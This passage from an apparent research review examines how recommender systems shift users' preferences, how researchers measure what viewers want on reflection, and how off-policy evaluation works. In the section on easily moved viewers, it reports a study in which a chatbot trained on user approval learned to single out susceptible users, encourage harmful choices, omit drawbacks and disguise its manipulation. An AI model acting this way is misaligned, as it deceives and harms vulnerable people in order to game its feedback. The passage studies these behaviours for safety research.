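The company then needs a way to judge the forecast. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and measure how far a policy departs from them, without trying to define good preferences. One option is no change at all, which they admit is crude, since people change their minds for good reasons. Another is the "natural" shift, ideally how a viewer's preferences would develop if she could take in everything available, with no system choosing for her. That ideal is close to a reflective preference and just as hard to observe, so they substitute how her preferences would develop under a recommender that picks at random.

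The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[value(xₜ, uₜ) − value(xₜ, sₜ)],

where xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ stands for her preferences under the policy, and sₜ for the preferences she would have had at that point under the safe shift. Suppose that after months of heated clips she values one at 0.9, and that after months of random clips she would have valued it at 0.2. That clip adds 0.7 to the distance. The total is large when she likes what she gets only because of what she got before.

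Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because only in simulation could they check its estimates against the truth. The simulated users followed a rule from economics, drifting towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy. They also chose more decisively in some regions of preference space, so a recommender would get more engagement from anyone it moved there. The researchers used 10,000 sequences of ten choices each for training and validation. They scored each policy on engagement, on what its recommendations would have been worth to users with their initial preferences, and on what they would have been worth after those preferences had shifted naturally.

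| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement, but its recommendations would have had no value to users by their original preferences. Its total score was 35% below that of the myopic policy, which scored 40% below the policy trained with a penalty for causing preference shifts outside those considered safe.

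These percentages depend on giving the three scores equal weight. The penalised policy was also bound to do well, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise the total. The comparison between the two unpenalised policies is more informative, since neither was trained to do that. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty lowers engagement slightly, but few companies would consider the reduction slight, because it is 30% of what reinforcement learning achieved without the penalty.

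The scores in the table also rely on knowing the true rule for how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, both to train the policies and to score them, the penalised policy still scored higher. But the estimated total for the unpenalised policy was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. A company that relied on the estimates would have seen signs of a problem but greatly underestimated it.

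The random recommender is also a questionable standard. It too moved the simulated users, towards a different region from the one the other policies favoured. On a real platform, a random feed's effect would depend on what people upload. If most political clips were angry, the "natural" shift could be towards anger.

### Shifts that no policy planned

The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the reinforcement learning policy did, but less strongly. A short horizon removes the reward for changing what users want, but the recommendations can still change it.

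*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses this effect mathematically for a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the response to each recommendation. The algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed, but in the paper's model they move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what the population likes. But the more it exploits its current estimates instead of exploring alternatives, the more it can polarise users. A viewer who slightly prefers one kind of content is shown more of it and comes to like it more, so her responses then seem to confirm the algorithm's estimate.

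The content a service has available also matters. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, who each receive 1,000 recommendations on a single topic. The recommender scores each available stance by how much the user has liked and watched it and how popular it is with all users, then recommends higher-scoring stances more often. It does not plan ahead. Users watch more of what agrees with them, and their opinions move towards what they watch.

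When the only stances available were −1 and 1, users liked more than 90% of what they saw and watched more than 90% of its length, and opinions moved strongly to the two extremes. With three to nine stances, polarisation fell below its starting level. With eleven or more, most users found something close to their own view and opinions hardly moved. The two-stance set therefore produced both the most engagement and the most polarisation, although it was balanced in viewpoint, with one stance for each side.

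More variety does not always protect people. Going from two stances to three adds a neutral one, which went viral in the simulations and drew opinions towards the middle. With an even number of stances there is no neutral option, and polarisation generally fell less. Variety also does little for a viewer if the ranking shows her only a narrow part of the catalogue. With 21 stances available and a recommender that heavily favoured each user's past likes, Davidson and Ye's measure of polarisation rose by about 34% in a population that started out mostly moderate, and their measure of extreme opinion rose by about 69%. Under the same conditions, a population that was already split became slightly less polarised.

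### Removing the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) approach the problem through the learning algorithm. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender might cause one by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Either would improve its accuracy without improving its predictions for the original readers.

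Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Myopic training is a common way to hide the incentive to change users, but they show that it can fail.

Krueger and colleagues' test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. An agent that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learning algorithms passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, although each still counted only its present reward. Those that happened to cooperate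 did better over time, so the selection step kept them. Even without that step, a myopic Q-learning agent went on cooperating in three runs out of five, because its current move tended to match its last one and it credited the current move with the reward from the last.

They repeated the comparison in a simulated news service, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and also made readers' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not make use of the incentive.

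Companies run a similar selection process by hand when they test several versions of a ranking system for weeks and keep the one with the best results. If each user stays with one version throughout the test, making users easier to engage will improve a version's results, even if every version learned only to predict the next click.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the games but not in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran that simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and offered an explanation. Swapping slows learning at first, which reduces drift, but it eventually makes the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders cause more drift because they keep showing readers the same topics.

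Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the objective instead. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they treat users' preferences as delicate. Their path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default, such as random recommendations. In the example of the strong-left user, showing a right-wing post would still lose 0.3 clicks now, but the 0.04 it adds to each later click would no longer count, so the agent would have no reason to show it.

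The agent can still respond to changes it did not cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing a person off the path into a river. Under the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way round, but if the person has fallen in anyway, it uses the short path. A simpler remedy is to reward the agent according to a fixed model of the viewer's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a viewer who became interested in politics by herself would then keep seeing too little of it. An objective that starts from her current preferences at each decision partly avoids that problem.

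In the news simulation, path-specific objectives reduced drift with little loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the reward for changing people, so it is safe only if the changes that happen anyway are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content she finds most interesting. An agent optimising only for her interest would radicalise her as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' penalty applies to the change itself, so it would penalise this, but it would also penalise a feed that led her to a worthwhile new interest.

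Path-specific objectives are also hard to use in practice. A company would need a causal map of how its recommendations affect people and a way to observe their beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot identify the relevant effects over more than one step, so the company would have to add assumptions about them. It would also have to decide which aspects of a person count as delicate, which is a moral judgement.

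### Viewers who are easy to move

The main objection to all these simulations is that their designers made the viewers movable. In Davidson and Ye's model, a user's next opinion is

λ × [w × stance + (1 − w) × current opinion] + (1 − λ) × initial opinion,

where w is the share of the video she watches and λ is her susceptibility, which they set at 0.9. Take a user who starts at 0.2, mildly in favour, and receives a video with a stance of 1. By their formula for watching, she sees 73% of it, and her opinion jumps to 0.73. Few people change their minds that much over one video. With λ at 0.2, she would move only to 0.32. Davidson and Ye report that the recommender then has much less impact, though the overall patterns are similar.

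The other researchers acknowledge making similar choices. Krueger and colleagues say that shifts occur in their news service "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and note that real settings may lack that property. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed up Kasirzadeh and Evans's work by studying agents rewarded for deliberate manipulation. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that tampering is happening now.

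The simulations can show that if recommendations change people's preferences, and some preferences yield more clicks than others, ordinary training can produce an agent that exploits this without anyone intending it. They cannot establish how easily people's preferences change. Kasirzadeh and Evans were almost certain to find exploitation, because they chose a version of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, and their rule for polarisation meant that tampering increased the agent's reward. Krueger and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as built in, because they found the behaviour in learners that were supposed to be myopic.

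Experiments with language models suggest that an agent may gain by manipulating people even when few of them are susceptible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval or disapproval. In one setting, users sought help with problems such as drug use. Some had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them to do what they were tempted to do. The rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so an average over all users would barely show the behaviour.

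In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later replies more highly. This setting comes closest to the route through the viewer in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Filtering out problematic conversations with another model worked somewhat better, though in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

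The researchers again invented the susceptible users, whose backgrounds made them easy to spot. A recommender would have to infer susceptibility from what people watch. It can also only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write whatever earns approval.

### How far ahead do working recommenders look?

A recommender's incentive to change viewers depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Russian internet company VK, write that recommenders typically optimise immediate feedback such as clicks. They add that some well-known reinforcement-learning systems, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. Their own music recommender counts rewards up to the end of a listening session,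 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. They tested it on logged data, which they reweighted because a different policy had produced the data, and not on live users.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of recommendations optimised for long-term satisfaction. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, comparing reinforcement learning over a session with a one-step-ahead policy. With reinforcement learning, users watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%.

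A session is long enough for the incentive to arise. In the example of the strong-left user, if the session had no fixed end, the agent would gain from showing her a right-wing post whenever γ was above about 0.88.

Some systems optimize for value beyond the current session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one that estimates the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The Chinese company Kuaishou ran it for 20% of the users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, a gain described in the paper as highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

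*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a different approach at Pinterest, a model that takes into account whether users will return to the images they save, on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a later Pinterest test of a method that also gives recommendations credit for what users do afterwards. That test ran on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. A system can have an incentive to change what users want even without reinforcement learning. If its training gives an image credit for a visit six days later, it gives credit for whatever brought the user back, including a new habit.

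Technical difficulties have kept horizons fairly short. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on short-video search, describes retention as a better sign of satisfaction than clicks but coarse, noisy and delayed, so it builds its reward from more immediate behaviour. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) notes that conventional reinforcement learning can be unstable in large industrial systems and sensitive to shifts in the logged data. It points to newer methods that avoid some of these problems by treating the task as sequence prediction. If these methods work well, training for longer horizons will become easier.

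Deployed systems therefore train on rewards beyond the next click, over periods from a session to a few weeks. They report gains in watching, clicking and returning, which cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed. *RecoMind* treats its extra viewing as evidence of satisfaction, but users may have watched more because the videos came in a better order, because the videos were harder to stop watching, or because the early videos gave them a taste for the later ones. Only the last is a preference shift, and detecting it would take a follow-up in which both groups watch the same videos.

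## How do researchers find out what viewers want on reflection?

A viewer could tell a survey that a heated clip matched her interests, regret the half hour she spent on clips like it, pick the calmer of two unlabelled feeds, and still refuse to pay a dollar for that feed. All four responses could be honest because they concern different things, namely a single video, the time she spent watching, which feed she prefers, and what she would give up to have it. Researchers have used all four kinds of response as evidence of a reflective preference.

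### Asking about one video

The simplest method is to ask viewers about an item they have just seen, as Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit did with tweets. Platforms also use such answers in ranking. In January 2017, according to Arab News, YouTube began promoting videos that it expected people to rank among the best they had watched recently. It based its predictions on a large, continuing survey, and wanted to keep people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube now lists satisfaction surveys among its signals, alongside search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, but the list doesn't show how much the survey answers count.

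After Meta added survey answers to its ranking, the match with users' "true interests" rose from 48.3% to more than 70%, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. Meta says that engagement and retention rose too. But if the survey defines a true interest, as it seems to, the higher match shows that Meta has become better at predicting answers to its own survey.

The wording of that question matters a great deal. Meta asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal in 2025, wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". Pinterest has asked "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?", and kept the wording vague so that people would apply their own idea of quality. A heated clip could score well on Meta's question but badly on Beaupré's. Researchers can test whether their conclusion depends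 on the wording by giving different versions of the question to random groups.

People also tire of surveys and start to answer carelessly or not at all. Pinterest has a policy against constant survey requests, so it collected ratings for only 5,000 of its billions of images, 1,000 from each of five popular subjects. Asking each person rarely, about randomly chosen items, reduces fatigue but yields few answers per person. Those answers are enough to compare two feeds but not to learn what one viewer wants.

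Non-response is harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 people see a survey and 200 of them would reject the clip they just watched. If 5% of those 200 answer and 10% of the others do, the company receives 10 rejections among 90 answers, or 11% instead of the true 20%. Meta adjusts its survey answers for sampling and non-response but still lists bias in sampling and delivery as something it needs to reduce. Adjustment works only if dissatisfied viewers differ from satisfied ones in some way the company records. Researchers can learn more by offering a random subset of viewers extra payment to answer and checking whether the reluctant respondents judge the clips differently.

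A viewer who is questioned right after a clip may also still be in the mood that made her watch it. The temptation model assumes that ratings give more weight to real value than choices do, but this is less likely to be true of a rating given two seconds after the clip than of one given a week later.

### Regret after a session

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. When participants closed a social media app, a notification prompted them to report how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it had been, and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The researchers got usable answers about 1,445 sessions, half of which lasted under 90 seconds. Regret averaged 3.46 on a seven-point scale. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, so regret depended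 mostly on circumstances and only partly on temperament.

People regretted long sessions only slightly more than short ones (a correlation of 0.20). Regret was more strongly correlated with staying longer than intended (0.48), and accounting for this overrun halved the estimated effect of session length. This supports the view that people mind losing control of their time more than spending it. However, participants reported the overrun and the regret in the same survey, and someone who feels bad about a session may decide afterwards that she had meant to stop sooner. Asking for her intention when she opens the app would prevent this.

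Regret is a poor guide to what the feed should contain. Regret was about 0.3 points higher between midnight and ten in the morning, even for sessions of the same length. Kleinberg and colleagues use W for the value of what the viewer could have done instead. W is high when she ought to be asleep, and that alone can make her regret an hour of excellent documentaries. Average regret was 3.80 for YouTube sessions and 2.53 for X sessions, but people may use the two at different times and for different purposes. Earlier work by Cho and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues summarise, gives more direct evidence about the feed. Users often regretted scrolling and following recommendations, but rarely regretted messaging or posting. To find out whether the ranking causes regret, researchers would have to randomly assign users different rankings within the same app and compare sessions at the same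 hours.

Ahmed and colleagues discarded 42 sessions because the answers came more than an hour late. Among the remaining sessions, delay made no difference to regret. This suggests that forgetting did not distort the answers, but an hour gives viewers little time to reconsider.

### Comparing whole feeds

Questions about single items can't show whether a viewer wants twenty heated clips in a row, so some researchers show people complete feeds without saying how they made them. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, combined this kind of blind comparison with an interview. They asked 400 American users of X to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the tone and quality of its posts. The other half read instructions to consider the same things and wrote a second description on their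 own. A language model used each description to pick and rank posts from a set of 20,000 from Bluesky, another social network. Participants then saw the top twenty posts from each of their two feeds side by side, in random order.

Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the first-description feed. The structured form produced no reliable gain. Among those who used it, 33% preferred the feed built after they filled it in, 28% preferred the earlier feed, and 37% preferred neither. Many of them changed so little on the form that they could hardly tell their two feeds apart.

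The interview helped mainly by uncovering details that people had left out of their requests. One participant asked for sports scores and highlights and got a feed largely about soccer. The chatbot found out that they meant American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. A researcher who had compared the first request with this person's clicks would have mistaken an incomplete request for a conflict between stated and revealed preferences.

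An interviewer can also suggest preferences that people didn't already have. The chatbot asked participants what to avoid and included "strong political rants" among its examples. A participant who agreed may have discovered a reflective preference for a calmer tone, or just accepted a reasonable suggestion. But the chatbot let people rate how much each preference mattered, which should filter out some of the weakly held ones. Randomly varying the examples would show how many of the remaining preferences came from the question.

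The interview also led participants to give lower ratings, even to posts from their first feed. The odds of giving such a post a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the group that used the form. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview prompted deeper reflection, but it may also have made people fussier. Either way, a study that interviewed people and then showed them only an engagement-ranked feed would record more dissatisfaction than it would have without the interview.

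Some participants found the interview feed too narrow and repetitive, and one described the alternative as "a bit more balanced". A Star Wars fan got less Star Wars from the longer description because there were too few suitable posts, so posts matching the fan's secondary preferences filled the feed. With so few posts to choose from, people may reject a feed even if the description was right. Researchers need to check that enough matching posts exist before they run the comparison. Both feeds were also based on what people said they wanted, so the study doesn't show whether either would have beaten a feed ranked by engagement.

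### Sliders for personal values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did use X's own ranking as the comparison. They worked with nineteen basic human values from the psychologist Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user sets a weight for each value between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

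score = Σ (weight × strength).

If a viewer sets caring at 1 and power at −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 3.

In one study, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own X posts, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X. They correctly identified the feed containing more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another study, 250 people set sliders themselves to adjust their feed, and recognised the resulting feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

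Neither experiment asked which feed people preferred. Viewers can express a preference through a slider only if it visibly changes the feed, but they might correctly identify the feed that emphasizes responsibility and still find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the order of the slider feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with a rank correlation of 0.06, and conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A random shuffle would also score about zero, so the correlation measures only how much the sliders rearranged the feed. Whether users would consider the result an improvement remains open.

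People who could move every slider ended up with much more content about caring, equality and tolerance, and only a little more about achievement, power and wealth. They may have meant these choices, but people also like others to think they hold these values, and the tendency to answer accordingly is called social desirability bias. Anonymous answers reduce this bias. Telling participants that they will have to use the feed for a month after designing it would probably help more.

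The pool of available posts also limited the test. Each feed came from at most about 270 posts, all of which X had already selected for the For You feed. If X had filtered out calm explainers at that stage, the sliders could not restore them. A fairer test would draw from the posts available before the engagement ranking.

### Prompts inside the feed

People forget about controls they have to look for, so the browser extension *Compass* puts its questions into YouTube Shorts. A viewer writes down what she wants to see more of or avoid, and the system occasionally asks whether a video fits what she wrote. It also suggests new requests. For example, if she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to filter out gaming clips.

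The system's developers tested it on 15 people over ten days. Eight had the prompts and seven had only a settings page. Those with prompts revised their requests 11.5 times on average, while the other seven made one revision in total. One of the seven forgot the system existed. Videos matching people's requests made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without.

The gap between those percentages comes more from how the videos were delivered than from reflection. The full version kept watching and liking suitable videos in the background and inserted 107 of them into people's feeds, whereas the other group had to restart the background process by hand. The requests included "Beatles History" and "Champions League", which look more like passing interests than considered views about how to spend one's time. People with the prompts rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time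 as better spent, but with so few participants those differences could easily be due to chance. Isolating the value of being asked would require giving both groups the same delivery system.

Researchers use other prompts to ask only whether viewers want to go on. In *Can't Stop* (2026), Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues studied 104 people for a week and interrupted anyone who had scrolled through short videos for fifteen minutes. Some interruptions were a pop-up suggesting a break. In others, the picture steadily faded or the phone vibrated more and more, for up to three and a half minutes. People stopped soonest with the pop-up, but their opinion of it fell quickly if they didn't stop at once. Their opinion of the fading picture held steady.

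People may not be most grateful for the prompt they obey fastest. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that when many viewers leave after a break reminder, the content has a strong pull on them, but some of those viewers may leave because the reminder annoys them. Researchers could find out how many by interrupting viewers for the same length of time without mentioning a break. They could also leave some sessions uninterrupted at fifteen minutes to see how many would have ended then anyway.

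### Choosing in advance

If temptation is strongest at the moment of watching, viewers' choices for next week should match what they want on reflection better than their choices for tonight do. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) tested this in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company. Customers kept an ordered queue of films and could have three discs at home at once, with no late fees. The queue recorded what they planned to watch, and the order in which they returned discs was a good sign of what they had watched first.

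To find out which films people felt they ought to watch, the researchers had 145 American volunteers score films as "shoulds", which offer long-term benefit, and "wants", which offer immediate pleasure. They used 500 of these films to estimate how the difference between the two scores depended on genre, age and other features, then applied that estimate to score all 17,258 films in the catalogue. The wartime documentary *Kokoda Frontline* ranked as the strongest "should".

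Over four months, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 discs. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of a day and a half. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively. Customers returned the two films in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time otherwise.

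The effect is real but small. Even when the worthier film came first in the queue, customers kept to that order in nearly 87% of cases. The true effect may be larger, because the scores are rough and some customers had finished the first disc before the second arrived.

It is also unclear whether customers made a mistake when they ordered documentaries or when they put off watching them. A customer might sensibly save a documentary for an evening when she has the energy for it. Milkman and colleagues reply that the delay shrank as customers gained experience, which they would not expect if the delay had been sensible. But customers may have learned either to watch the documentaries they ordered or to stop ordering ones they only felt they should see. In the second case, the mistake was ordering the documentaries, and customers were right to put them off. An experiment could separate these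 explanations by offering people the same menu for tonight and for next week, letting them revise their advance choice when the time came, and asking later which films they were glad to have watched.

### Paying for a limit

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would give something up to spend less time online, rather than just say they wanted to. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and installed an app on their phones. A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not override a limit immediately.

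The limits were optional, but 78% of participants set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks. Participants' use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The researchers also had them choose between three more weeks of access to the limits and various sums of money. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the access, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without it.

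In a separate arm, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The two-selves model leaves out this kind of habit formation. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use, whereas the model assumes that viewers forecast their own behaviour correctly.

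Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. They measured 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from a model of how habits would amplify the effect in the long run, which assumes, among other things, that demand is linear. The effect also varies widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

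Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, whose surveys guided them to set limits that matched their stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues concede that the tool would probably have had less effect without this guidance. As evidence that participants weren't just being polite, they point out that people kept the limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used them also tended to show other signs of wanting help.

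For the viewer with the heated clips, the main shortcoming of a screen-time limit is that it restricts only time. Her choice of a limit can show that she wants less YouTube, but she might want the same feed for half as long. A similar study of content could sell her a filter on heated clips that she could not switch off until the next day. The most she would pay for it would be better evidence about the mix she wants than anything in the Quickflix or screen-time data.

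### A study that could find a gap without creating one

Any survey contains mistakes, and these alone can look like a gap between what viewers watch and what they want on reflection. Suppose a viewer wants every clip she finishes but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. In a survey of a single feed, she will seem to reject 10% of what she watches. If she judges two feeds that differ only in the weight on predicted engagement, she will seem to reject 10% of each, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. If she truly rejects 20% of one and 50% of the other, the same error rate produces 26% and 50%. Errors that are equally common in both feeds therefore make a real difference look smaller but can't create a false one.

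A study built on that comparison could run for four weeks as follows.

1. Both feeds draw on the posts available before any engagement ranking. Each participant gets both, in alternate weeks and random order, without knowing which is which.
2. Three times a day, the app picks a finished item at random and asks whether she would want others like it in next week's feed. The question doesn't mention balance, tone or regret, and its wording varies between random groups.
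3. A week later she sees some of the same items again and answers again. A random half of participants first spend a few minutes writing down what they use the service for, whichever feed the items came from.
4. Everyone receives a fixed payment for taking part. A random subset gets extra for answering every question, so that the researchers can see what the usual non-respondents think.
5. At the end she chooses which unlabelled feed to keep for another month, or takes a sum of money to accept the other one, and the researchers honour the choice.

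Coders who don't know each viewer's answers then classify the posts by viewpoint, by tone, and as light or serious. If the rejected share rises with the weight on engagement, it should do so on both occasions and under every wording. A rise that appears only among people who did the writing exercise depends on that way of prompting reflection. To detect a rise in the rejected share from 20% to 25% four times out of five, the researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers per feed. A hundred participants who answered half of their daily questions would supply about 2,100, which leaves some allowance because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

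## What can logs show about feeds that were never served?

A four-week study needs a second feed and people willing to use it. A company with a large log of past recommendations might avoid both through off-policy evaluation, which uses the log alone to estimate how viewers would have responded to a feed the company never served. The estimate can come close to the result of a real experiment, but an ordinary log is not enough, because the old recommendation policy decided who saw what.

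Suppose 500 keen viewers finish 80% of whatever they see and 500 casual viewers finish 40%. The old policy shows a heated clip to 90% of the keen viewers and 30% of the casual ones, and everyone else gets a balanced clip that presents both sides of the argument. In the log, viewers finished 70% of the heated clips and 45% of the balanced ones. Each viewer is equally likely to finish either kind, and the gap appears because the heated clips went mostly to keen viewers, but an analyst would naturally conclude from the log that heated clips hold people better.

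### Weighting the record

The remedy weights each viewer by the inverse of the propensity, which is the probability that the old policy would show this item to this viewer. A casual viewer had a 30% chance of getting a heated clip, so each one who got it counts as 1/0.3, or 3.3 viewers. A keen viewer had a 90% chance, so each one who got it counts as 1/0.9, or 1.1. Weighted this way, completion is 60% for both heated and balanced clips.

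For a new policy that mixes items in some other way, the inverse-propensity estimate of its value is

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ),

where n is the number of impressions, aᵢ is the item shown, xᵢ is what the system knew about the viewer, and rᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 if she finished and 0 if not. The old policy, π₀, is called the logging policy, and π is the new one.

This estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. The old policy must have had some chance of showing everything the new one might show, which is known as overlap. The company must also know the old policy's probability of showing each item, and should record it when the choice is made. Estimating these probabilities afterwards, as Matveev and colleagues did for their music recommender, can introduce bias. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*,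 add that a viewer's response should depend only on the item she was shown. This assumption is reasonable for a single slot on a home page but doubtful in a feed, where a viewer may welcome a calm clip more after nine heated ones.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 impressions. For each one, the old policy showed a heated clip with probability 0.8 or a balanced one with probability 0.2, whoever the viewer was, and the viewer said whether she was glad to have seen it. The company wants to estimate how often viewers would have been glad under an even split, so it weights each heated impression by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each balanced one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

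| | Heated | Balanced in viewpoint | Rate as logged | Estimate for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 800 | 200 | – | – |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Finished | 480 | 90 | 0.57 | 0.525 |
| Glad | 240 | 120 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The estimate for completion is (0.625 × 480 + 2.5 × 90)/1,000, and the estimate for gladness is calculated the same way. Compared with an even split, the old policy got more completions and fewer glad viewers, which is the pattern a test for exploitation is meant to detect.

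The measure of exploitation, r(π), counts only clips that viewers finished, so the log has to link each viewer's answer to her viewing record. Suppose everyone who was glad of a heated clip had finished it, and everyone who finished a balanced clip was glad of it. Then 240 of the 570 finished clips, or 42%, were unwelcome under the old policy. Applying the weights to both numbers gives 150 of 525, or 29%, for the even split. The company could repeat the calculation for any other mix and trace how r(π) changes as the ranking puts more weight on engagement, without serving any of those feeds. Weighting cannot establish whether "glad" is a good measure of a reflective preference.

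### Bias and noise

The 200 viewers who saw a balanced clip carry half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on their answers. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 640 here, meaning the 1,000 weighted impressions give roughly the same precision as 640 unweighted ones. If the old policy had shown balanced clips only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

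Companies often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but the cap introduces a bias. If the old policy showed balanced clips 1% of the time and weights are capped at 10, the expected estimate of completion under an even split falls from 0.525 to 0.345. Capping therefore underestimates how much viewers would welcome more of the content that the old policy seldom showed.

Other estimators reduce the noise at less cost. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, sets out the main ones. The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

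V_SN = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

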